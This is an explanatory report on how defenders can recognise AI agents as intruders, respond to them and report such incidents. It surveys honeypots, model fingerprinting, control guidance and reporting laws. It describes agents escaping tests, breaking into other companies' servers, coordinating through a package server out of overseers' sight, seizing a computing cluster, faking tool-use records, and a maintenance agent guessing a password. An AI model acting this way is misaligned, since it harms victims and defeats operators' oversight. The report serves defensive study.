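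These counts are also out of date. Sysdig's two cases and the "numerous incidents" that CISA had handled by November came after the last of them. Attackers targeting a particular bank or ministry also have no reason to visit a random decoy. A smaller trap on the web produced a more promising result. According to a summary on daily.dev, one researcher's decoy website received 58 requests in 19 minutes from a single address on the Tor anonymity network. The visitor switched between tools, picked fake credentials out of hidden comments in the page and changed strategy partway through. A skilled person could have done all of that, so this is only a plausible detection.

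### Recognising a model by its habits

Pasquini and colleagues have designed traps that work without the agent obeying planted instructions. Their decoy services offer something an intruder wants, such as login keys, in exchange for ordinary-looking information. To connect, the visitor must state which model it runs on. It may also have to write a short explanation of a change to get the keys, and different models word and arrange such explanations differently.

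Other steps test the scaffold, which Pasquini and colleagues call the harness. The service can delay its answer to see how long the scaffold waits before giving up. It can also hand out a password, because some scaffolds mask passwords before the model sees them. If the visitor tries to log in with a masked version, the defender can infer that it is using such a scaffold.

With 15 candidate models, the method picked the right one about 90% of the time. In a separate experiment with four scaffolds, it was right in 92% of runs. When the researchers told agents to give a false name for their model, the stated names stopped being useful, but their writing still helped identify the model.

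A victim usually wants to know first whether a model was involved at all. Every visitor in these experiments was an agent, and the method's writing analysis picks the known model that matches most closely, so it would pick one even if a person had written the text. Text that a model did write might also come from a person who asked a chatbot for it. The method is most useful once other evidence points to an agent, for example to find out whether two intrusions involved the same model.

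Network traffic can also show that a model is in use. LameHug had to contact a model from its victims' machines, which a defender could in principle notice. But if the agent runs on the attacker's own computer, the victim can't see those calls. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that employees install without permission, adds that an agent using a local model makes no such calls. It also explains that agents are hard to spot on a programmer's computer, because programmers routinely edit files, install packages and open encrypted connections.

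In *ANT* (2026), researchers recorded the network traffic of agents at work and tested 13 existing analysis methods on it. The methods could infer some of what the agents were doing but often missed malicious tasks that resembled harmless ones. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a plain script can pass for an agent by using software made for agents.

### Why most alarms could be false

When hostile agents are rare, even a very accurate detector can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm. In a hypothetical example, a company records 1,000,000 sessions, and hostile agents run 100 of them. Its detector catches 95% of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, so it raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones.

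| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile agents | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everything else | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |

The detector raises about 1,095 alarms, of which 95, or about 9%, are correct. The rest might come from backup scripts, programmers in a hurry and the company's own agents. Most alarms are false even though the detector makes few mistakes per session, because other sessions outnumber those of hostile agents ten thousand to one.

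A second test helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, it will keep about 90 of the 95 true alarms and only one of the 1,000 false ones, so about 99% of the remaining alarms will be correct. But independence is hard to achieve, because a well-written script may look like an agent in both its speed and its tidy output. If half of the false alarms pass the second test for such reasons, only about 15% of the remaining alarms will be correct.

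A signal that is useless for screening all traffic can be quite good evidence in an investigation. Suppose the company has already found a break-in and is examining 1,000 suspicious sessions, and agents ran 100 of them. The original detector will flag 95 of the agent sessions and about one other, so nearly every flag will be right.

This also qualifies the claim by Mittelsteadt and colleagues that honeypots produce almost no false alarms. The claim is true when the goal is to detect any intruder, but if the goal is to detect AI agents, almost all of the 8 million attempts Palisade recorded would have been false alarms without the further tests.

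### The case for putting detection first

Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the defence against hostile agents into four layers. *Delay* means slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities, *defend* means making targets harder to break into, *detect* means identifying the agents' activity, and *disrupt* means making it harder for the agents to operate and putting them out of action. They want governments and companies to prioritise detection for three reasons. Much of the other defensive work depends on it, since defenders must find an attacker's servers before they can shut them down. Research on detection has also barely begun, and policymakers have almost no data on how common such attacks are.

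Modelling by Lohn suggests that modest improvements in detection can sharply reduce an attacker's chances, because an intruder who has to keep trying also has to keep avoiding detection. In a hypothetical case where an agent needs ten attempts and each has a 10% chance of being noticed, it gets through unnoticed about 35% of the time. If the chance per attempt rises to 20%, that falls to about 11%. These figures assume that each attempt is an independent chance to catch the agent and that somebody acts on the alarm.

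The second assumption is doubtful. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study that found that security teams receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day and leave 67% of them unreviewed. The GeoServer intruders benefited from this lack of review. One proposal is therefore to have AI sort the alerts. In a controlled test that the report cites, analysts with AI help finished investigations 45–61% faster. Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that such a system could itself dismiss a real attack or be manipulated by a prompt injection.

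Their other proposals are identities for legitimate agents, more honeypots designed for agents, a common standard for the alerts that AI companies publish, and an exchange where companies could share what they observe. They call the combination "detection-in-depth" because they expect any one method to miss a lot.

The argument is strongest for detecting intrusions of any kind. A security team can often notice an intruder quickly without knowing what it is. Elastic matched each stage of the Hugging Face break-in to detection rules it already offered, which look for behaviour such as credential theft. Recognising the intruder as an agent matters more for the third reason, the lack of data, because nobody can count agent attacks without telling them apart from other attacks. It also seems to matter for finding the operator, since Hugging Face spent a week looking for a human attacker.

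### Who can see the evidence

Victims see what reaches their systems, but not the prompt that started it or the model's reasoning. The company hosting the model sees both, along with the account that sent the requests. But it may not know whether the target is real or whether its owner has agreed to a test, so GTG-1002's operators could pass off their attacks as security work. The company also sees only its own share of the activity when attackers divide the work between different companies' models, as in the Mexican government breach.

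When an attacker uses a freely downloadable model, there may be no provider to ask. The prompts then exist only on machines the attacker controls, so investigators depend on the attacker making a mistake. Pasquini and colleagues mention a campaign in which Unit 42 identified both the model (DeepSeek) and the scaffold (Hermes Agent), but only because the attacker accidentally left session logs and configuration files exposed.

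SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* compares the victim's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack with the one OpenAI published five days later. The comparison shows how much an account of an attack depends on who gives it, because only OpenAI could say that there was no outside attacker.

That fact determines which of the three kinds of agent activity it was. All three can send the same commands to a server, so a victim can't tell them apart through better traffic analysis unless the agent leaks its instructions.

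Outsiders also have trouble identifying agents on the open web. After a report that thousands of agents had been using an abandoned German wiki as a message board, volunteers looked for more by searching for the agents' odd names and repeated phrases. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that they traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, though much of it has not been independently confirmed. The volunteers could read the agents' posts, but on most of the sites they couldn't tell who was running the agents.

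### Identities and logs for legitimate agents

Another approach is to make legitimate agents easy to recognise, which would reduce the large amount of unexplained activity that investigators have to sort through. Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic* reports that the security company Thales now counts AI agents as a third category of automated traffic, alongside good and bad bots. Thales finds legitimate and malicious automation hard to separate because both use the same channels.

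Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose giving each agent an agent ID, a lasting identifier that it would present to every service it deals with. The ID would come with facts such as who runs the agent, which model it uses and what it may do. A registry would confirm that the ID is genuine and still valid. They want operators of critical infrastructure, starting with health care and finance, to require an ID from every outside agent.

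They illustrate this with an imaginary hospital whose agent files insurance claims. The agent presents its ID to an insurer, which checks it and lets the agent in. The agent then starts requesting a patient's past insurance records, which its ID doesn't cover. The insurer blocks it and calls the hospital, which finds from its logs that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent. Without the ID, the insurer would have seen only unusual requests and not known whom to call.

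An ID would also help with the maintenance agent that guessed a password. If that agent had its own account, the agency would see at once that the guesses came from its own software. If the agent shared an administrator's account, the agency would suspect an employee or an intruder with stolen credentials. In either case, the agency would still need the agent's logs to establish that nobody had told it to guess.

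Only the organisations that build and run agents can set up such accounts and records. CISA and the NSA published guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, on 1 May 2026 with the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for those who design, develop, deploy and operate agents (A&O Shearman, *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, 2026). When announcing it, CISA (2026) noted that organisations are increasingly building agents into critical systems. The guidance can make an organisation's own agents easier to account for, but a victim still has to identify unknown actors by other means.

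A valid ID doesn't prove good behaviour. The hospital's agent, for example, kept its ID after it was hijacked. Attackers can also steal IDs, and those who run their own models will mostly not have one. A missing ID would be informative only if most legitimate agents carried one, and at present they don't. Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite a study in which six of 30 agents imitated human visitors' traffic. They also expect IDs to work poorly for agents that use an ordinary web browser, because a service may have no good way to request one.

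### How confident a label can be

A victim can often safely label activity "automated" from its own records. Calling it the work of an "AI agent" is usually a judgement of probability, and a reasonable one when a single session is too fast for a person and also reacts to surprises that no script's author could have foreseen. The evidence from the Sysdig intrusion of 10 May is probably about as good as a victim's own records can provide, but a person working with a chatbot could still have carried it out. Any claim about which model was used should be even more tentative.

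To confirm a classification, analysts generally need the prompts or the agent's own logs, which may come from the provider, the operator or a server the attacker failed to secure. A victim who reports an "uninstructed agent" based on traffic alone is guessing. An incident form therefore needs a field for the analyst's confidence and a way to change the label later, as Hugging Face would have had to do within a week.

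These limits affect some uses of a separate category more than others. At the rates in the invented example, automatically screening all traffic for hostile agents would produce mostly false alarms. Investigators examining a known break-in can sometimes apply the label with reasonable confidence. Totals based only on victims' reports will be unreliable because they will miss agents that left no distinctive traces and include some people and scripts that looked like agents.

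## What defenders do differently when the intruder is an agent

Establishing that an intruder was an AI agent takes time and often requires records that someone else holds. Doing this during an incident is worthwhile only if defenders then respond differently. One way to test whether they should is to compare the same intrusion carried out by a human and by an agent.

### One intrusion, four intruders

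People probably carried out the GeoServer intrusion by hand, moving from a public map server to a web server and a database server. But a worm could have taken the same steps, and so could an agent that a criminal launched with Artex or one that escaped from an AI company's test.

| | Person | Malware (a worm) | Human-directed agent | Uninstructed agent (escaped from a test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
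| Who can stop it | The agency; police, if they find the person | The agency | The agency; the model's provider, if there is one | The agency; the operator, by switching it off |
| How fast it moves | Days or weeks | Minutes, but only by routes in its code | Minutes to hours | Minutes to hours, perhaps with many agents at once |
| Evidence to keep | Logs and copies of disks and memory | The same, plus a sample of the code | The same, plus exact timings and any text the agent left | The same at the agency; transcripts, instructions and model version at the operator |
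| Whom to call | CISA and the FBI | CISA and the FBI | CISA, the FBI and the provider | CISA, the FBI and the operator |
| When to resume | After closing the flaw, replacing passwords and removing hidden access | After cleaning every infected machine and closing the flaw | As for a person, but expecting another attempt soon | As for a person at the agency; at the operator, after testing the new containment and finding out why the agent attacked |

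The agency's first moves are much the same in every case. It has to disconnect the affected servers, close the flaw, replace stolen passwords and look for hidden ways back in.

The worm is the easiest to contain because it can't find a new route when one is blocked. To contain a person or an agent, the agency has to cut off every route at once.

Responders sometimes leave a human intruder alone for a few days to learn what else they have reached. Waiting is much riskier with an agent. The one that Sysdig recorded in May took less than two minutes to log in to a second machine and copy a database.

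If a criminal's agent runs on a hosted model, the provider can close the account, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002, but the criminal can open another account or switch to a downloadable model. The operator of an escaped test agent can shut down every copy and has no reason to restart it in secret. However, the agency has to find that operator first.

The choice of whom to call also affects other victims. The FBI says in its *Cyber Strategy* that it leads the US government's threat response to significant cyber incidents, which includes identifying the same actor's other targets. When the intruder is an escaped agent, the operator can probably identify those targets faster because it has the agent's transcripts.

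Classifying an intruder as an AI agent changes most of the operator's response, but for the victim it mainly changes one phone call and the estimate of how soon the intruder will return.

Sometimes the victim and the operator are the same organisation, as with the maintenance agent that guessed a password. TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* quotes Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, who predicts that internal policy violations, not malicious attacks, will cause at least 80% of "unauthorized AI transactions". That category is broad enough to include staff who share too much information with an AI system, but Porter's advice also fits the maintenance agent well. Porter wants companies to write separate response plans for AI incidents, log what their AI systems do, and include lawyers, personnel staff and the model's owners in the response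 team.

### The October guidance, stage by stage

The fullest official advice for operators is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Hale (2026) points out in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* that it is meant especially for models that are unreleased or run with reduced safeguards. Most of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face fitted both descriptions.

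Much of the advice on preparation is standard. Operators should give agents only the access they need, let them connect only to approved addresses, and route that traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies link nine of their ten technical controls to existing security guidance. The tenth, telling agents the limits of their task, has no real counterpart for ordinary software.

Some standard measures have a new purpose, though. Security teams normally divide a network to keep an intruder from moving through it. The agencies also want operators to limit communication between their own agents, "to prevent unauthorized coordination", and to use infrastructure only once where possible. At OpenAI, a fresh package server for each run would probably have prevented much of the agents' coordination. But discarding servers also destroys evidence unless the operator first copies the logs to a place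 the agents can't reach.

The advice on model weights goes furthest beyond ordinary practice. The agencies want operators to find and restrict channels through which an agent could copy weights or run a model that nobody monitors. A company loses valuable property when a thief copies its weights, but if an agent copies the weights it runs on, the operator may also lose the ability to stop it, because a copy on another machine could keep working after the original shuts down. An agent with access to an unmonitored model could use it for work that never appears in the operator's transcripts. These risks are plausible, since OpenAI's agents took control of a computing cluster in July.

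Operators should also write a control policy in advance for responding to particular scenarios, and build the means to enforce it automatically. Such a policy might have helped OpenAI on 27 June, when staff let the test continue after an alert. If the policy had listed unauthorised messages between agents as a reason to stop, the decision would not have depended on whether the people on duty understood why the messages mattered.

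The agencies expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, so they want operators to attack their own controls before relying on them, using both people and AI systems. However, operators should use AI systems for this only where an agent that strayed outside the test couldn't harm critical systems. This limit matters because several of the summer's incidents began as tests.

The detection stage has one practice on monitoring for unexpected activity and another on checking and securing the monitors. Operators should search for places where agents could leave each other notes, and Johnson reports that the agencies warn against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data. People can't read tens of thousands of transcripts,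 so the practical options are to have them check samples and to add simpler alarms, such as one for any connection to an unapproved address.

Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories tightened containment quickly after the summer, but that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept up with what models can do. OpenAI's experience supports this, since the company learned of the Hugging Face attack only after it was over.

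In the response stage, the agencies list evidence collection before shutdown. With a human intruder, responders sometimes have to choose between the two, because switching off a server erases its memory. But an operator should usually stop its own agents first, since it can normally keep their transcripts afterward. It also needs network logs that the agents can't access, because agents may tamper with their transcripts.

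Deciding how much to stop is harder. If OpenAI had ended one suspicious run in July, hundreds of other agents and the message board would have remained. Johnson describes the agencies' call for "shut down policies" on when a company should take a model or test offline. A good policy would also cover anything the agents share, such as a message board.

The recovery practice, verifying and strengthening containment before resuming, differs most from what security teams are used to. After an ordinary intrusion, a team can remove the intruder by rebuilding the server. But an operator that restarts a test is running the same model again, and after OpenAI's restart the agents soon found another way out. The agencies want executives to be briefed on the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart.

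AISI restarted more cautiously. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes the institute committed to: tighter controls on internet access, real-time monitoring, and a review of how it designs the tests and their environments. With help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, it resumed most testing around the start of October, about two months after the incident.

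None of AISI's three changes affects the model, which makes sense for an institute that tests other organisations' models. A developer can retrain its model, so it should have to meet a higher standard. Mythos 5 often attacked in AISI's replays, and a developer that checked only the containment around such a model would be relying on that containment never to fail.

### What victims can use

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The agencies wrote it for organisations that train or test agents, and say only that it may also apply to those that deploy them. A hospital that finds somebody else's agent in its network has not trained, tested or deployed that agent.

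Under the guidance, operators should set up channels for affected third parties to report incidents, and should coordinate with those parties. Both measures work only if the victim and the operator find each other. Hugging Face had no reason to use an OpenAI reporting channel, because it believed the intruder was a criminal's agent.

The complaint is less fair to the guidance as a whole. The preparation practices are meant to prevent escapes, and Hugging Face would have been safest if OpenAI's agents had never got out. But the practices are voluntary, and they do little for the victim once an agent has escaped.

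In Zurier's article, Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, says that if the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, it should warn the fourth in time and tell it what to look for, what to do first and whom to call. He imagines someone at a small water utility getting this warning at 2 a.m. and having to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. Louis Eichenbaum of ColorTokens, another security company, wants the government to help pay for shared round-the-clock monitoring and to supply detection rules that work in the tools these operators already have.

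Thomas and Eichenbaum were discussing attacks that people start, but most of their suggestions would help against agents that attack without being told to. A victim of these agents would also need a contact who can ask the large AI companies whether the attack is coming from one of their tests, and an account, based on the operator's transcripts, of what the agents read, copied and passed on. Hugging Face could replace a stolen credential without this help, but it couldn't tell from its own logs that agents had shared the credential on a message board.

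### Deciding who can act before an alarm

CISA's alert of 30 November gives potential victims more practical help, although it covers only attacks that people start with agentic offensive frameworks. CISA tells organisations to watch for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. It also tells them to send their logs to a separate platform, protect those logs from tampering, practise copying disks and memory quickly, and designate people who can carry out containment steps already approved and tested.

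That last piece of advice matters most when the intruder is fast. If an agent needed only four hours for the whole intrusion, a delay like CISA's wait for permission to install its monitoring software in the GeoServer case could use up all of that time.

The FBI gives similar advice in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. It advises security teams to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services (Mboizi, 2026, *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response*). The campaign identifies six shifts in the threat and pairs each with one defensive action (Hale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*). Its topics include AI-driven attacks, stolen machine credentials (the passwords and keys that programs use) and compromised software updates.

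All 55 FBI field offices are taking part in the bureau's new plan, and one aim is to reach victims faster (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*). Brett Leatherman of the FBI's cyber division explains why: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others" (Constantin, 2026, *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*). This is close to what Thomas asked for.

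It is too early to say whether the campaign will work. In *Examining FBI's New "Countershift" Cyber Resilience Initiative* (The IT Nerd, 2026), John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, says such campaigns usually achieve very little. He has more hope for this one because several agencies are involved, and he considers its recommendations solid, but he wants funding for towns that can't afford to follow them. A second person on the night shift would probably help a utility worker more than written advice would.

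Quick containment also does harm when the alarm is false. In the earlier invented example, only about 9% of a detector's alarms were correct. If every alarm disconnected a machine, the company would mostly be interrupting its own staff and backup scripts, and an attacker could set off alarms on purpose to cause an outage. The authority to act should therefore depend on how much damage a mistake would do. Software can safely block a single login for ten minutes, but somebody who knows the plant should decide whether to shut down a pump.

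Some companies will want to let defensive AI agents make such decisions. AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026) presents research in which popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, used for defence, could be turned against their users. A defensive agent that can disconnect any machine would be a valuable target for hijackers, so it needs narrow permissions too.

### How far ordinary security goes

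Even preapproved containment would have come too late in the attack that Sysdig recorded. The agent needed only 113 seconds on the second machine, and a person could hardly have opened the alert in that time. A barrier already in place, such as a login key that didn't work on the second machine, might have stopped it. Measures taken before an attack matter more when the intruder moves faster.

Patching, least privilege and segmentation (dividing a network into separate parts) work without anyone knowing who the intruder is, which is a strong argument against expecting the AI-agent label to help much at the moment of defence. If the agency had closed the GeoServer flaw before 11 July, none of the four intruders could have got in that way. A barrier between the map server and the database server would have made the rest of the intrusion harder for all of them.

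Mario Vuksan argues in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), an opinion piece for CyberScoop, that nearly all of the year's agent incidents ran through the software supply chain, which has little to do with how capable the models are. The package server at OpenAI fits this account. But the agents used it to exchange messages, which a company could have missed if it checked only whether its packages were safe to install.

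Ordinary measures work best when they close a route completely. When they only make success less likely, an agent's persistence matters. Suppose each attempt to get past a barrier has a 1% chance of working. A person who gives up after 20 attempts has about an 18% chance of getting through, while a group of agents that makes 500 attempts has more than a 99% chance. This assumes the attempts are independent, which they often aren't, because a patched flaw stays patched no matter how often someone tries it. But a company with thousands of passwords and settings will have some weak ones, and agents can search for them continuously. Defenders can prepare for this by no longer relying on intruders to give up, and they can do so without deciding whether a particular intruder is an agent.

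The label matters more when the agent belongs to the organisation. Least privilege can limit the maintenance agent only so far, because the agent needs extensive rights to update servers. If the agency treats the guessed password as an ordinary intrusion, it will choose a stronger password and close the case. But the agent will still lack the password it needs, and at the next update it may look for another way in.

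## Who must report an agent incident, to whom and how fast

Whether an incident must be reported depends on who runs the affected server, not on whether an AI agent caused it. If a federal agency's maintenance agent got into a database server by guessing, the agency would have to notify CISA within an hour of identifying the incident. A private company usually would not have to report the same incident to anyone.

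Cyber reporting rules mostly put the duty on the victim, who is often the only law-abiding party that knows about an attack, while AI reporting rules mostly put it on the developer. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, gives the usual reason for choosing the developer: companies know far more than governments about the technology and its risks, and might otherwise be reluctant to disclose serious events. When an agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company, both sets of rules are relevant, and the victim and the developer each know things the other doesn't.

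### CISA's new form

CISA released a new version of its online reporting form on 9 November. The form is meant to help analysts notice when attacks on different organisations belong to one campaign (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). Anyone can file without signing in, and CISA estimates that a report takes 30 minutes, including gathering the information. For now only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*), and reporting is voluntary for everyone else.

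The form lists malware, social engineering, hacking and insiders as types of incident, and uses ATT&CK terms for the intruder's behaviour. CISA's draft, the *Prioritized Voluntary Incident Reporting Form Question Set*, also lists "Human (or technology) errors" and "Other", but has no question about AI or agents. The live form may differ from the draft in its details, but neither Pogorelec nor Mascellino mentions such a question among the changes.

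A victim could still mention an agent in the free-text summary or under "Other". The draft also has an optional attribution question, where victims can name "the threat actor" and give any identifying information. Hugging Face could have written "autonomous agent system, operator unknown" there in July. But CISA couldn't reliably count or search for agent cases if every victim described them differently, and a victim who left the agent out would still have filled in the form correctly.

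The draft does list "Loss of Control" as one of several things that can happen to user accounts or personal data, meaning that the owner no longer controls who has them. An AI safety researcher who searched CISA's reports for that phrase would find incidents such as stolen passwords rather than loss of control over an AI system.

An AI company whose agent has broken into someone else's servers would have more trouble with the draft form than the victim would. The form is written for the "impacted entity" or somebody with permission to report for it, such as a law firm, and the AI company is neither. OpenAI could have reported the takeover of its own package server, because it was the victim of its own agents, but the form has no obvious place for a company to report that its agent attacked another company.

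### Deadlines for victims: CIRCIA and NIS2

Many private victims in the United States will soon have to report too. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) required CISA to write a rule for organisations such as utilities and hospitals. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still there when Mascellino wrote in November. Once the rule takes effect, covered organisations will have to report a qualifying incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

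The Act sets a fairly high threshold for reporting. An intrusion qualifies if, for example, it causes a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability", and the rule will determine what that means in practice. A report must include, where applicable, identifying or contact information for each actor the victim reasonably believes responsible, so a victim who suspects an agent but doesn't know whose it is would have little to enter there.

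The EU's NIS2 directive, which member states put into their own national laws, covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and courier services. Its threshold is lower in one respect, because an incident is significant if it "has caused or is capable of causing severe operational disruption" or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. An organisation could therefore have to report an agent that gained control of an important system and did nothing with it.

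Under NIS2, the victim must send a national authority or response team an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the victim suspects "unlawful or malicious acts". An escaped test agent's acts may be unlawful without being clearly malicious, but most victims would suspect a criminal. The final report must cover the type of threat or root cause that probably triggered the incident. This is the closest any of these cyber rules comes to requiring the victim to report that an agent was involved, and the victim may have heard from the operator by the time the report is due.

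### What the AI laws count as an incident

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if the AI directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
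- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Loss of control is not on this list, so it counts only through its results. If an escaped agent read another company's engineering drawings and left, its developer could plausibly decide that there was nothing to report. The argument for reporting would be better if the agent had copied customers' home addresses, because EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right. (The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but a hacking test would not normally fall under it.)

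A voluntary code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets firmer deadlines. A developer that signed the code has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company, which is much closer to what happened in July. It isn't clear whether a break-in that damaged nothing would count, because the deadlines apply to serious incidents, which the Act defines by their harm. The code also lists loss of control among the risks that developers must assess, so a developer may have to plan for losing control of a model but not have to report every time it happens.

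California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mentions loss of control. Developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One of the four kinds of incident is "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". Another is theft or alteration of model weights that results in death or injury. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage.

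The remaining kind of incident is a model deceiving its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, whether or not this causes harm. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show "materially increased catastrophic risk". Some of the July behaviour looks rather like this. In a test designed to measure hacking, OpenAI's agents had built working techniques for faking records of their tool use. The catastrophic risk condition is the harder one to meet, and California officials judged that the Hugging Face attack as a whole fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting.

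New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's definition closely but sets a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred. It does not require them to report an escape that falls outside the definition.

### The voluntary layer

The US agencies' October guidance is voluntary, but it defines a reportable event more broadly than the other schemes. It is the only one that treats an agent breaking its operator's limits as reportable even when there is no injury, damage or victim. Its last three practices ask operators to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for telling NIST, the NSA and CISA about near-misses as well as incidents.

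The White House has asked for more. In October, according to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to report incidents with their models at once and repair any harm quickly. Within days, it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for this. The task force is looking at a wider range of events than the guidance covers, Hoefer notes, including breaches and jailbreaks. A company might therefore have to report the same escape through two federal channels, unless Michael's process and the agencies' channels are merged.

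Voluntary reporting has improved somewhat in a year. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) listed no information on any framework at Anthropic for reporting serious incidents. It did include a promise to notify the US government when a model needed protections above a certain level. In October 2026, Anthropic itself told the government about the visa applications its model had filed.

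Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta, whose models also escaped from tests over the summer, did not sign, and neither did the United States or China.

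*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), NIST's slides for the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Sharing is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments so that everyone can learn, while reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority. The Paris Call's alerts look more like sharing, and are better suited to warning other laboratories about a new escape route than to telling an authority that a particular company needs help today.

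### One escape under eight schemes

Suppose that in March 2027 a Californian AI company is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model. On 1 March an agent leaves the test network, finds an exposed password and logs in to the servers of a courier company that delivers in the United States and the EU. It gains administrator rights over the system that plans delivery routes and copies some configuration files, but changes nothing. The courier's staff discover the intrusion on 2 March and lock the agent out. On 20 March the AI company finds the courier's password in its logs and realises what happened. In this example, the CIRCIA rule has already taken effect, and the courier is large enough to be covered by both that rule and NIS2.

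| Scheme | Who reports | To whom | By when | Must anyone say that an agent did it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA's form | The courier, if it wants to | CISA | No deadline | No |
| CIRCIA | The courier, if the loss is "substantial" | CISA | 5 March | No, though the report identifies suspected actors where possible |
| NIS2 | The courier, if the disruption could have been severe | A national authority or response team | 3 March, 5 March and about 5 April | Not explicitly; the final report gives the likely threat or root cause |
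| EU AI Act and code | The AI company, if this is a serious incident | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay; 25 March under the code | Yes, if it reports |
| SB 53 | Probably nobody | California's Office of Emergency Services | 4 April, if the law applied | Yes, if it applied |
| RAISE Act | Probably nobody | New York State | About 23 March, if the law applied | Yes, if it applied |
| October guidance | The AI company, if it wants to | The courier, federal agencies and the public | No binding deadline | Yes |
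| Paris Call | The AI company, if it signed | Presumably other signatories | No deadline | Not specified |

The courier has to report first, although it knows the least about the incident. It may have to send two or three notices by 5 March, none of which has to mention an agent. The AI company knows that an agent did it and that nobody told it to, but may have no binding duty to tell anyone. It is doubtful that even the EU's duty applies, because the incident may not meet the definition of a serious incident and because the company could argue, as with the July attacks, that testing an unreleased model is exempt as research.

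### Where the reports overlap

The victim has to file most of the duplicate reports. If the courier's shares trade in the United States, it may also have to disclose the intrusion to investors. If the agent copied customers' addresses, data-breach laws would also require the courier to give notice in the EU and in each affected US state.

Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, an article by the consultant Patrick Miller, describes a panel that the US Government Accountability Office held in July 2026 with six industry representatives. Those from financial services said that a single incident could require a report to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, another under the proposed CIRCIA rule within 24 to 72 hours, and a third under securities rules within four business days. Each rule defines a reportable incident differently.

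Another kind of duplication occurs when the victim and the operator both report. The victim would report a hack by persons unknown, and the operator would report an AI model that left its test environment. Unless someone connected the two reports, the event would be counted in both the cybercrime and AI figures, and the police might go on looking for a criminal, as happened after the attack on Hugging Face.

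This could be fairly easy to fix. CISA gives each report a number, and its draft form lets a victim cite that number when sending more information later. If the AI company could cite the victim's number too, CISA would have both accounts in one file. The company would have to ask the victim for the number, so it would also have to tell the victim what its agent had done.

### Where nobody has to report

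None of the binding rules in the table requires the operator to tell the victim. This is the most serious gap for the courier, which needs to know what the agent read and whether it passed the password on. The operator could send California a complete report within 15 days without telling the courier anything. The guidance's practice on affected parties fills this gap, but only for companies that choose to follow it.

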